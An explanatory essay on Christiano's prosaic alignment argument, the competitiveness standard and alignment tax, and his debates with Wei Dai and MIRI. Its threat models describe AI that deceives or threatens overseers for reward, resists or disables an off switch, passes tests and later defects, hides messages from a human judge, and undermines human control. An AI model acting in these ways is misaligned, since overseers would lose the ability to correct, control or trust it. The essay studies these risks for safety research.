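# Paul Christiano on prosaic AI alignment and why safety techniques must be competitive

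## The 2016 argument for working on AI built from known methods

Prosaic AI alignment is research on how to align advanced AI that developers build with existing machine-learning methods and their foreseeable extensions. "Prosaic" distinguishes such AI from AI that would first need a new theory of intelligence. Paul Christiano coined the name and argued for this research in *Prosaic AI alignment*, a post published on 19 November 2016. In related posts he argued that an aligned system should also be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient and capable as the best AI, aligned or not, that anyone could build by any means. Both ideas have drawn criticism, and they can now be checked against ten years of AI development.

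According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He wrote the 2016 post before all of this and before finishing his PhD in learning theory, which Filan (2021) dated to 2017 in a podcast introduction.

Christiano calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. An aligned system can still misjudge what people want, and confining a hostile system, however securely, does not count as aligning it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that it tends to get more reward next time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does technical research meant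 to ensure that new AI systems have a positive impact. In 2016, some of its researchers doubted that anyone could align prosaic AI.

### What "prosaic AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can handle the whole range of tasks people can. Christiano defines prosaic AGI as AGI that can replicate human behaviour and involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Engineers would still learn which particular approach succeeds, work out many details of designing and training large models, and get experimental data, but the definition excludes any discovery that changes how researchers think about intelligence. In his 2018 summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gave the example of a neural network trained with a variant of reinforcement learning, using code that somebody could already write, which might become AGI with enough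 computing power and tuning.

Christiano put the chance of building AGI from known methods at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that depend on understanding how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of possibilities, and 20–40% if asked what AGI without new ideas would look like. If a guess from 1990 could be that close, a guess from 2016 was probably good enough to plan research around.

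### Code for the AI, but none for aligning it

In 2016 a programmer could write a program and say that it might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, but nobody could do the same for an aligned system. According to Shah's summary, Christiano had two approaches to building an aligned system in mind. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers what people value from their behaviour and then pursues it. The other was a system that carries out instructions given in natural language. Christiano said neither was "shovel-ready". Researchers would have needed some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

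Christiano's example of what could go wrong is a decentralised autonomous organisation, in effect a firm run by software. Suppose someone uses RL to train such a firm to maximise profit, which is easy to compute and so provides a clear reward. A very capable system might beat human firms at making and selling cheaper widgets, but the same training would favour swaying government policy, extortion and manipulation wherever they also increase profit.

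For a while this may go well for the owners. The shareholders capture the value as long as they keep effective control of the computing hardware and the reward signal, and the public is likely to benefit as long as existing laws and institutions can govern the firms. Both conditions hold only while the firms are weak enough to be controlled. As AI improves, the firms become much more powerful than their owners or the police. They were trained on a profit figure rather than to serve the shareholders' interests, and that figure tracked those interests only while somebody could step in.

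Christiano drew the general lesson that researchers could use RL to optimise a concrete, easily calculated reward, but not to interpret and carry out human wishes. A commenter later objected that reward is only a signal that shapes how a system thinks, so a well-chosen schedule of rewards might produce a mind that does carry out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system that scores well need not be trying to score well, but replied that his point was that nobody knew how to choose such rewards. That seems to me the right reading of his argument. It makes the claim narrower and easier to defend, because it requires only that a high score is weak evidence about what a system is trying to do.

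### Why the work could start before the AI existed

Christiano disagreed with the view that whoever builds AGI will learn how to align it in the process. He allowed that having the AI at hand might make researchers several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on what developers would learn while building prosaic AGI, such as the network architecture, the optimisation method or the auxiliary training objectives. An approach that worked for even one choice of those details would have been a big accomplishment, and researchers could then ask how much it depended on that choice.

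He supported this by putting a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting. In the worst case for early work, some detail of the future system is unknown, and each possibility requires a completely different approach to alignment. A researcher who starts now can assume the most likely possibility, which has probability *p*. An hour of this work is as useful as an hour spent after the detail is known if the assumption is right, and useless otherwise, so its expected value is *p* times that of the later hour. Knowing the detail in advance therefore speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

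If *p* is one quarter, a thousand hours of work today have a one-in-four chance of being useful and are otherwise wasted, so on average they yield 250 useful hours. That reduces the value of the work by a factor of four, or by less if the approaches overlap at all. This is a real loss, but it is far too small to support the claim that nobody can do meaningful work yet.

The bound applies to an average, and Christiano conceded that an unlucky researcher could have far less impact than one who knew what to work on. Another commenter asked whether the formula should use the least likely possibility. The commenter reasoned that a research community would spread its effort, and that if it gave 5% of its effort to an outcome with a 5% chance, learning that this outcome was the true one would multiply the useful effort by twenty. Christiano answered that he meant the first unit of extra effort,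 which goes to the most likely case. Both calculations are correct for the situations they describe.

A more serious limit is that the bound helps only when the most likely outcome has a decent probability. If that probability is one in a hundred, waiting could make the work a hundred times as valuable. Christiano answered that the details most likely to matter were large-scale decisions about architecture, and that there were not many of those to choose from. This is plausible for prosaic AGI, whose definition already excludes unknown unknowns. The bound doesn't help with AI that depends on an idea nobody has had yet, because there is no list of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

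### Why it should come first

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that even if AGI needed a new idea, it would probably also use many existing techniques, and researchers would have to deal with any alignment problems those techniques bring. If aligning prosaic AGI turned out to be very easy, researchers should be able to solve the problem quickly and move on. If it turned out to be infeasible, getting strong evidence of that early would be valuable, because the world would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

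Christiano also considered timing. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and he thought AI that arrived soon was much more likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps 10 times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. Alignment work has diminishing returns, so each hour adds more when fewer people have had time to work on the problem.

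If someone gives early AI only a 10% chance, and an hour of work is worth 1 in the late case and 10 in the early case, as Christiano guessed, the hour's expected value is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. More than half of that comes from the case this person considers unlikely. Christiano offered the multiplier of 10 as a simple heuristic and did not derive it. With a multiplier of 2, the early case would supply less than a fifth of the value, and the argument from timing would be much weaker.

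### How the forecast fared

Christiano was right on the main point, since deep learning at scale produced today's frontier systems. A forecast of "more than 10%" now looks very cautious. An early sign was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in May 2020. In *scaling hypothesis*, Gwern called it the largest neural network yet trained, by more than a factor of ten, and noted that the gains from size had continued when many people, Gwern included, expected them to fade.

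Whether all this happened without a qualitatively new idea depends a little on what counts as one. Researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, after Christiano's post. He had listed model architectures among the details still to be filled in, so by his own classification the Transformer was not a qualitatively new idea. A critic could fairly reply that this classification is so broad that few advances would count as qualitatively new.

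He was less right about the route to AGI. He expected that superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from RL, because extending other methods beyond human performance would take new ideas. Instead, developers first pretrained networks to predict enormous quantities of human writing, and used RL at large scale only later. Pretraining gave these systems a working grasp of natural language, which gave developers a practical start on one of the two approaches that nobody could write code for in 2016. In this respect, progress in capabilities helped alignment more than Christiano had led readers to expect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI developer Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

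RL has since become central after all. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers train AI agents with RL "to get as much reward as they can". He wrote that this could lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. The profit-maximising firm posed the same problem in the 2016 argument. Developers are still improving both stages of training. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's view that they should stop for now because their security is too weak to keep the resulting methods from being stolen.

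The time window he named in 2016 runs from 2026 to 2036. In November 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In 2016 he thought that a world that suddenly had prosaic AGI would probably be all right, but with an unreasonably high chance of disaster. In September 2026 he estimated the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and by November he described the one-year risk of an AI takeover as closer to 10% than to 1%.

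The head start he argued for has not produced a solution. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the answer while they are rapidly improving. This does not refute the case for starting early, which rested on expected value, but the people who thought the problem infeasible from the start could still be right.

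The 2016 post contains only an early version of Christiano's argument about competitiveness. In a short passage on behaving cautiously, he observed that if everyone agreed to handicap their AI systems, anyone who did not fully comply would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might rapidly overtake the rest. He did not ask how much a safe system may cost or use the phrase "alignment tax", now the usual name for the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one.

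## Why Christiano asks that safe AI be competitive

In a 2017 post on research directions for what he then called AI control, Christiano pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. He wrote that the only question about a safe system is how much its builder has to sacrifice to get it. Ideally the sacrifice would be close to nothing, and the defectors who worried him in 2016 would then gain little by leaving out the safety work.

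### What counts as competitive

Christiano's benchmark is the best AI that anyone could build, which is harder to match than the best system on the market or the best one that happens to be safe. An alignment technique falls short if it needs much more data or computation, requires extra engineering for every new application, or forces developers to use or avoid particular methods. For example, a proposal might be safe only as long as nobody uses reinforcement learning. Following it may have no disadvantage today, but if RL turns out to be the best way to build capable agents, developers who follow the proposal will have to build worse ones.

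Christiano would count a strategy as a success even if it added some overhead, as long as the overhead was sublinear, so that the share of resources going to alignment research and to running the safety measures shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that the overhead is the square root of the total effort. A project of 100 units then uses 10 on alignment, or 10%, and a project of 10,000 units uses 100, or 1%. With a flat 10% overhead, the larger project would use 1,000.

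Christiano (2017) turned the requirement into an exercise in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January of that year. A researcher starts from a "benchmark AI", a capable system that may well be unaligned, and looks at its ingredients, such as the learning algorithm. The researcher then tries to build an "aligned analog" from the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must remain so as the ingredients improve. Each possible benchmark poses a different problem.

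His worked case was model-free RL, in which a system learns from reward which actions to take without first learning a model of its surroundings. Here the ingredient is the training algorithm, and the developer still needs a reward that captures what people want. Christiano proposed to build that reward in rounds. A human expert trains a weak agent, for instance by demonstration or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together and think for longer, so they find better decisions than the agent would alone. They use these decisions to train the next agent. If somebody invents a better RL algorithm, the developer can use it in the same procedure, and the aligned version benefits too. The procedure had large gaps, including that nobody knew how to make sure the expert and agent together would outperform the agent while remaining aligned.

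### Why the technique has to scale

Christiano calls a technique scalable if it keeps working as the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful. His Arbital essay *Scalable AI control*, which has the same title as the slides, contains two examples of techniques that don't scale.

In one example, a user controls an RL system's reward with a button and presses it whenever the system completes a task. This would work for weak systems. But a world-class party planner trained this way would plan parties that look good to the user, whether or not they are good, and a still more capable system might deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Better learning therefore makes this system less safe. In the other example, a car learns to drive by copying a human. However good the learning algorithm becomes, the car still takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights,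 as a person does. It stays as safe as the human it copies but falls behind cars that learn to drive well by their own methods.

A technique that doesn't scale can also require little work at first and much more later. If every advance in learning requires a new idea about alignment, developers have to keep funding that research, and sometimes have to choose between waiting for it and going ahead without it. Christiano pointed out that capabilities might change very quickly once AI systems do much of the AI research, which would leave little time to fix alignment techniques.

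Christiano was more lenient about overhead in the Arbital essay than in the 2017 post. He wrote that a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy would seem great. A permanent 1% overhead fails the sublinear standard because it grows in proportion to the project, but he would evidently have accepted a small constant percentage in practice.

Christiano did not offer scalability as a forecast. He guessed in the essay that developers could do nothing special about alignment and still be fine, because by the time they could build AI that does anything well, they would have learned to build AI that does what they want. He studied less favourable paths because early work could make a difference there.

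### The difficulty of guessing the cost

Christiano asks for competitive safety techniques, rather than accepting a moderate loss of performance, partly because nobody knows in advance which losses will be moderate. Researchers can usually tell whether a proposal might be competitive, but if it isn't, they can rarely tell how far short it will fall. A ban on RL, for example, is clearly a handicap, but in 2017 nobody could have said whether AI systems would lose 2% of their performance or nearly all of it. Christiano thought that people in this position tend to decide, too optimistically, that things will probably be OK. He also expected a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee to have a better chance of working with the ones they can't.

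This is a good reason for researchers to set a demanding goal. It doesn't show that a developer should reject a technique whose effect on competitiveness is unknown, since the effect might be small. Christiano accepted that his standard might be impossible to meet, though he had not yet seen a fundamental obstruction. If there was one, he wanted to understand it in detail so that researchers would know which weaker goal to try.

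### What happens to a careful developer acting alone

If only some developers adopt a costly safety technique, Christiano wrote, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from people who want unaligned AI. Governments could in principle mandate enough investment in alignment, but he expected this to be difficult even within one country. A country that held back its own AI industry would also risk losing its position to a less prudent one.

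The 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* gives an example of how caution might put an AI's operators at a disadvantage. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. Its operators can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand. If they refuse, they permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them, and a less careful rival gets the accelerator.

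Christiano thought the pressure to compete would exist even without war or an arms race, because most resources are still unclaimed, above all in space, and whoever develops technology faster will claim more of them. Perfectly secure property would let cautious people keep what they had while they took their time, but they would still get less of what is unclaimed. He also doubted that the first developer of a very capable AI would have much of a lead, because other systems almost as good would already exist.

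The strength of this argument depends on whether careful developers' disadvantage compounds. In an illustration with invented numbers, careful developers start with 90% of all resources, and everyone else starts with 10% and doubles their resources each year. If the careful group multiplies its resources by *g* each year, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's after *t* years is 9 × (*g*/2)^*t*, and the others catch up when *t* = ln 9 / ln(2/*g*).

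| Cost of caution | What happens to the careful group |
|---|---|
| Grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2-fold | Others draw level after about 8 years |
| Grows 1.8-fold a year | Others draw level after about 21 years |
| Grows 1.98-fold a year | Others draw level after about 219 years |
| Loses 10% once, then grows 2-fold | Keeps 89% of resources for good |
| Loses 10% in the first year, and each later year's percentage loss is 29% smaller than the last | Share settles at about 86% |

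If the careful group starts with a nine-to-one lead, a 10% loss every year erases that lead in two decades, while a single 10% loss lowers the group's share by only one percentage point. The last row roughly follows the earlier square-root rule, with effort doubling each year. Its yearly losses shrink fast enough that their total stays bounded, which is a good reason to care whether an overhead is sublinear as well as whether it is small today.

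The illustration leaves out a lot. A group that holds most of the world's resources could use them to regulate everyone else well before 21 years are up. But an uncontrolled AI could do terrible damage long before its owners hold half of the world's resources, and even a one-off delay could be decisive if the first group to reach some capability could shut the others out. I think the argument shows only that a careful developer acting alone can survive a one-time or fading disadvantage much more easily than a permanent drag on growth, not that safe AI must have no disadvantage at all.

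Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem, but added that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no rivals. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without competition.

### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

Christiano conceded in 2017 that society will be able and willing to pay something for reliably aligned AI. But the higher the cost, the harder it is to get everyone to pay it, and he wanted researchers to make that coordination problem as easy as possible. He had made a similar point in the slides, where he said that if alignment research falls short, developers have an incentive to skimp and unaligned AI grows in influence. This creates a legal and political problem, which is easier to solve the closer researchers came to succeeding.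 A technique that is slightly less than competitive is therefore still very valuable.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk Christiano gave on 29 August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. According to the entry, he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists as further reading a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, whose title expresses much the same idea.

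*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, treats alignment as a challenge that would remain even if AI became more competent. The alignment tax applies only to that challenge. At the maximum, which LessWrong's *alignment tax* page calls "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. The page says the real tax probably lies between this and no tax.

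Christiano's first response to the tax is to get people to accept it, which, according to EA Forum, can mean persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The alternative is to reduce it, which researchers can do in two ways. One is to advance the kinds of AI that are easier to align. For example, someone who thinks a system with readable beliefs is easier to align than an opaque neural network could work on making the readable kind more capable. Christiano placed MIRI's outlook in this category. The other is to make the algorithms that already work best easier to align, as in his search for aligned analogs.

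Christiano himself preferred to work on reducing the alignment tax, in large part because he thought extra effort would achieve more there. He told 80,000 Hours that the outcome probably depends more on how people behave, including how much they invest and whether they can reach agreements, than on technical research done in advance. But he thought expanding that research by 10% would be very cheap, while changing people's behaviour by a similar amount would be a huge undertaking.

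ARC, the research organisation Christiano founded, still works towards a low alignment tax. In a recent post, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity described a plan to watch a neural network as it trains, estimate from its internal structure how often it would fail catastrophically, and train it until that estimate is acceptably low. The researcher hopes this would produce an aligned system with a "manageable alignment tax", which is a looser standard than a tax whose share shrinks towards zero. The plan is far from complete, and some parts still lack a precise mathematical statement.

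### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued with Christiano in the comments on a post about Christiano's disagreement with MIRI. Dai thought Christiano was too optimistic about matching unaligned AI and MIRI was too optimistic about outpacing it.

Dai thought that aligning a system with complex human values would probably take extra work, because such a system needs a human controller, or some process for working out what people value, at its core. That makes it more complicated to design, code, maintain and secure than a system that only maximises paperclips, and each new version might lose the alignment of the last. Christiano replied that he expected some extra work but hoped the amount would be sublinear. When another commenter predicted a strong trade-off between safety and performance, he answered that there would obviously be some overhead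 and that the open question was whether it would be 1,000%, 10% or 0.1%.

Sublinear overhead is compatible with Dai's point about design, because a developer might build the component that handles human values once and then reuse it. Maintenance and security are harder to reconcile with sublinear overhead, because they come up again with every revision. If they grow in proportion to the rest of the work, the overhead is linear.

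Christiano also raised a hard case himself: a system that learns to predict how people would judge translations, then searches for the translation they would rate highest. The search is useful, but presumably it can also find text that wins a high rating by manipulating the reader. Christiano said this problem might well be insurmountable, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

Dai then asked whether Christiano was looking for a transformation that turns any AI into an equally efficient aligned one for a fixed amount of work, and said that obviously no such thing exists. Christiano agreed that requiring a fixed amount of work was too strong. He wanted a recipe for each research programme that might produce powerful AI. The recipe would use the programme's hardware, model designs and optimisation algorithms to build an aligned AI that could compete with the programme's own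 product. He suspected that some programmes have such a recipe and others don't, and he expected that showing a programme has none would convince people to treat it with care. Dai doubted this because people would assume that another route to competitive aligned AI was still open. Christiano thought that would be enough, because people could then either take the other route or continue with the programme and agree that the danger called for other measures.

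The narrower goal is more plausible, but it does not guarantee competitiveness as Christiano defined it. If the most capable systems come from a programme that has no recipe for safety, safe systems from the other programmes will still be less capable.

Dai argued that even where recipes exist, they may not combine. Developers could merge the products of two programmes into a more efficient unaligned AI for which neither recipe works. Christiano planned to handle one technique, then another, then the two together, starting with the combinations that developers seemed most likely to deploy. He expected many combinations to cause no trouble and others to cause some, and he admitted that the plan had little chance without new abstractions. The number of possible pairs supports his doubt, since ten techniques form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Checking combinations one by one could therefore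 become an overhead that grows faster than the number of techniques.

Dai also argued that aligned systems may have to wait for slow humans to settle difficult questions, such as how to merge safely with another AI, while unaligned systems go ahead. Christiano thought simple arrangements would capture most of the gains from merging. Two equally powerful AIs could build a joint agent to secure resources, then toss a coin later to decide which AI gets to use them. Dai objected that anyone with diminishing returns would much prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything or nothing. Christiano regarded bargaining as largely a separate problem from alignment. That fits his definition of alignment, but a developer still loses time while its system waits for an answer.

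Dai wanted people to look for other ways of reducing AI risk while this research continued, in case the conditions that Christiano and MIRI each needed did not hold. Christiano roughly agreed, and named improving human cognition and institutions as a contender. He still thought alignment research had the most leverage, because he was more optimistic than Dai about getting a definite answer, positive or negative.

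## MIRI's alternative and the points of disagreement

Christiano wanted to align whatever systems machine learning produced. Several MIRI researchers doubted that anyone could, and wanted to understand intelligence well enough to design an AI on known principles. Their programme, agent foundations, studies how an idealised reasoner should make decisions, form beliefs and delegate tasks. Good answers would let a developer build a practical AI that approximates this ideal, and explain why the AI does what it does.

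The dispute went on for years. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of the disagreements are messy and nobody has made them precise. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI but found much to like in Christiano's approach, wrote the most useful account of the intuitions behind each side.

### Understanding intelligence before building it

*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk Nate Soares gave at Google when he was MIRI's director, compares alignment with chess. With an unlimited computer, a programmer today could play perfect chess by building the whole tree of possible moves and working backwards to see whether White can force a win. Before Claude Shannon's paper on computer chess, nobody knew how to do even this. No real computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from this procedure what a practical chess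 program has to approximate.

Soares thought alignment was still at the earlier stage. Even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not write a program that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. With such a computer, he could write a program that powerfully optimises the future, but not in a direction he chose. In that sense, researchers understood capability better than alignment.

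The off switch was one of his examples. Suppose a robot scores points for filling a cauldron and has a button that suspends it. If it expects a lower score when suspended, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. One repair adds a compensation θ to its score whenever someone does press it:

θ = (best expected score from normal work) − (best expected score from suspension)

If normal work is worth 0.9 and suspension 0.5, then θ is 0.4 and the robot expects 0.9 either way, so it no longer gains by interfering with the button. But Soares pointed out that this robot behaves exactly as if the chance of a press were zero. It would approve a software update that deletes the button's code, or build a helper that ignores the button.

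MIRI (2017) described a similar problem in decision theory, which usually assumes a sharp boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, so the usual ways of defining what would happen if it acted differently fail.

Taylor explained why MIRI thought such puzzles mattered for learned systems. A person can follow why a chess program picks its move if the program assumes its opponent will make the best reply. Gradient descent produces a neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step to improve its score, and this gives the builders no comparable explanation. They can train a network to predict which mathematical statements are true without learning anything about how to reason well under mathematical uncertainty, because they cannot read any method the network has learned for doing so.

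### What the two sides shared

Taylor used "the MIRI view" to mean a combination of the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, since MIRI's staff did not all agree. She thought Christiano shared their basic picture of the danger. In this picture, a highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, such as making paperclips, and very capable systems will by default gather resources and deceive their operators. The best way to score highly on a reasonable-looking objective is usually strange and bad, and patching one such failure leaves the underlying problem in place.

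MIRI expected to find simple principles behind the apparent mess of good reasoning. Christiano thought reasoning might be as hard to formalise as biology, and he took the success of deep learning as evidence that AI systems do best when they learn their rules of reasoning. He also argued that because there were so few safety researchers, they were unlikely to invent better AI than the rest of the field. Their best chance of being competitive was to find ways of directing the field's technology towards human values.

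Christiano also doubted that MIRI's puzzles had to be solved first. People get by without a settled decision theory, and an AI might help them with their immediate aims without one. Taylor found this promising. She thought MIRI was wary because the idea was vague, and the same puzzles might return once someone made it precise.

Christiano and MIRI came closest to agreeing about tasks that nobody can score quickly. Astronomers make good predictions about distant galaxies that they can observe only indirectly, so some rules of reasoning evidently carry over from tasks with feedback to tasks without it. An unaligned AI might acquire such rules through brute-force search, and a competitive aligned AI would need them too. Christiano mostly accepted this and favoured foundational research on it, though not quite the kind MIRI favoured. Taylor hoped that foundational work could produce a correct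 algorithm, though one far too slow to use, and that Christiano's training in rounds could turn it into a practical system.

### MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda

MIRI and Christiano shared some common ground, since MIRI also worked on aligning machine learning systems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed eight research topics, some of them inspired by conversations with Christiano. It also cites his argument that alignment techniques have to scale.

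Taylor led this work. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, she assumed that future AI would still rely heavily on something like deep learning and might arrive within a couple of decades. She wasn't confident of this, but thought it deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She also said that a safe system ideally shouldn't need significantly more computation than its competitors, which is close to Christiano's standard.

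One of the topics was how a system can detect that its training data do not determine the answer to a question. Taylor started from an existing method called "knows what it knows" learning. The learner sees one example at a time and must estimate the probability that a person would give it a certain label. It can either answer or decline and see a label, and it loses if any answer is off by more than a set margin ε. The learner therefore keeps every model that has done well so far and declines whenever those models disagree by more than ε. The labels it sees then help it discard the wrong models.

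When the set of possible models is small, the learner can win with high probability without declining too often. But the guarantee assumes that the true model is in the set, and no real system can hold a complete model of the world among its hypotheses. Taylor was working on a weaker assumption, under which the system's initial beliefs only have to give the truth some minimum probability. The agenda as a whole aimed at unusually strict guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time would not be good enough.

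### Whether anyone can align a learned system

In his 2016 post, Christiano responded to doubts at MIRI that prosaic AI alignment is feasible. He argued that infeasibility is very hard to establish because it means ruling out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. He compared it to claiming that nobody can break into a particular computer system. He thought no existing argument came close to the rigour required, so it was unwise to consider infeasibility very likely.

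This is a good reply to someone who claims to know that the problem is impossible, but a weaker one to someone who expects solving it to take too long. The comparison with computer security is also a problem for Christiano's position, because a developer who says that a finished AI is safe is claiming that none of the countless ways it could go wrong will happen. That is why MIRI wanted developers to know which problem each part of a system solves, and to be able to state and check every assumption behind their case for its safety.

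Taylor noticed that Christiano's goal had a "universal quantifier" in it too, because he hoped to turn any AI technology into a competitive aligned system, whereas MIRI had to find only one good design. She thought this was the likely reason his approach would fail if it was doomed. She was still somewhat optimistic about it, but concluded that other people should simultaneously pursue approaches without this weakness. Christiano later narrowed the goal to finding a separate recipe for each research programme, which did not remove the difficulty.

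A commenter under Taylor's account argued that the contrast between messy and principled AI mattered less than what researchers could prove. On this view, solving alignment requires a mathematical definition of an aligned AGI and a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that some algorithm meets it. Christiano disagreed. He argued that if the only reason to expect a system to be intelligent is that it imitates intelligent people, it might give no cause for alarm even without new theory, depending on whom it imitates. The commenter replied that such a system would be merely human. Enormously sped-up emulations of human brains might end the danger by taking absolute power, but the commenter did not think this was what people usually mean by solving alignment. Christiano conceded that nobody knew how to build such an imitator that could compete with the best RL systems. His example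 therefore shows that safety without a proof is conceivable, but leaves open whether a competitive system could be safe without one.

A proof that prosaic AI alignment is infeasible would have been useful to both Christiano and MIRI. Christiano had argued that if it was infeasible, the world would have to rely on coordination, and he thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence before they seriously considered a different approach to AI or the necessary agreements. MIRI wanted leading developers to choose designs that are easier to align, and such a proof would have given them a reason to.

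Wei Dai expected a long list of practical disadvantages rather than a proof. Taylor thought a pattern might be almost as good as a proof. Researchers might build aligned versions of many algorithms and find each one weaker than the original because it lacked some source of power. If they kept adding the missing sources and finding more, they could have good reason to think this would never end.

### Matching rivals or getting ahead of them

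Christiano's competitive standard is meant for a world in which aligned and unaligned systems coexist. MIRI hoped that one careful project would get far enough ahead to change that situation. In 2017 it worked backwards from a good outcome. People would need a long stable period to decide what future they wanted, and before that, someone would have to end the immediate danger of an AI catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the abilities it needs for the few scientific and engineering tasks that would produce a technology capable of ending the danger.

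A commenter under Taylor's account described the same strategy of building the smallest system that can stabilise the situation, then "buy[ing] a whole lot of time". The commenter warned against asking the first superhuman AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection and carry it out. This is an older idea of Yudkowsky's, called coherent extrapolated volition.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the plan in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a system it intended to build itself. It also thought a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended, so developers could not skimp on safety by keeping the system weak. Limiting the system's abilities was an additional precaution, because each further ability has to be aligned and can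 go wrong.

The careful project's lead has to last longer than the extra time it spends on alignment, but it doesn't have to match its rivals forever. MIRI expected that fixing most kinds of AGI afterwards would mean "long, multi-year delays". Yudkowsky likewise argued in a 2017 article that alignment adds significant development time. If alignment takes an extra two years and the project is one year ahead, its rivals finish a year before it does. MIRI hoped to shorten the delay by choosing an understandable design from the start, and to protect the lead through secrecy and strong security. It believed no existing project met all its conditions.

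Christiano expected the first developer of very capable AI to have only a small lead, so he had no reason to rely on this plan. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he also rejected the idea of a "pivotal act", MIRI's term for a single intervention that removes the danger. He thought aligned systems could reduce the risk gradually by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. His alternative doesn't require a decisive lead, but aligned systems must be capable and common enough to use those opportunities first.

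### Whether training for a property produces it

Christiano's method treats alignment as something developers can train for. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent trained it to score well on competence, they should look for an aligned one that works because it was trained the same way on competence and alignment together.

Yudkowsky objected in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system on an objective, even an exact one, does not make that objective the system's goal. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim, and many use contraception.

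The same thing can happen in a much simpler system. Taylor and colleagues retold a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to distinguish types of bug on microscope slides. It was very accurate, but it had learned to look at the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed between types because the lab had prepared each type on a different day. A classifier that recognised the bugs themselves would have scored just as well, so the lab could only have told the two classifiers apart by testing them on new slides.

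In Taylor's own, far stranger example, a developer searches for a short program that does well on many games and learning tasks. One such program simulates a universe until a civilisation arises in it, gives that civilisation the tasks and returns its answers. The civilisation has its own aims, so it might answer well throughout the tests and act against the developer later. Taylor thought such a search was very likely to produce an unaligned AI. She claimed only a non-negligible chance, say more than one in a billion, for this particular program, but a high test score could not rule it out.

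Christiano replied in 2022 that evolution is a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He preferred to compare training with animal breeding. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought they would quite likely show those traits across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the process carefully, he thought it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

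That answer accepts that training may fail eventually, so the disagreement is then about when it will fail. If it fails late enough, AI systems could first do much of the remaining alignment research. The analogy is weakest where overseers cannot see what they are selecting. In her 2016 talk, Taylor described an AI that writes stories for a human judge. It might plagiarise, or hide a message that takes far more computation to find than to insert. She wanted to train such a system to produce a report that helps the judge assess its work. Following Christiano, she and her colleagues called this problem informed oversight.

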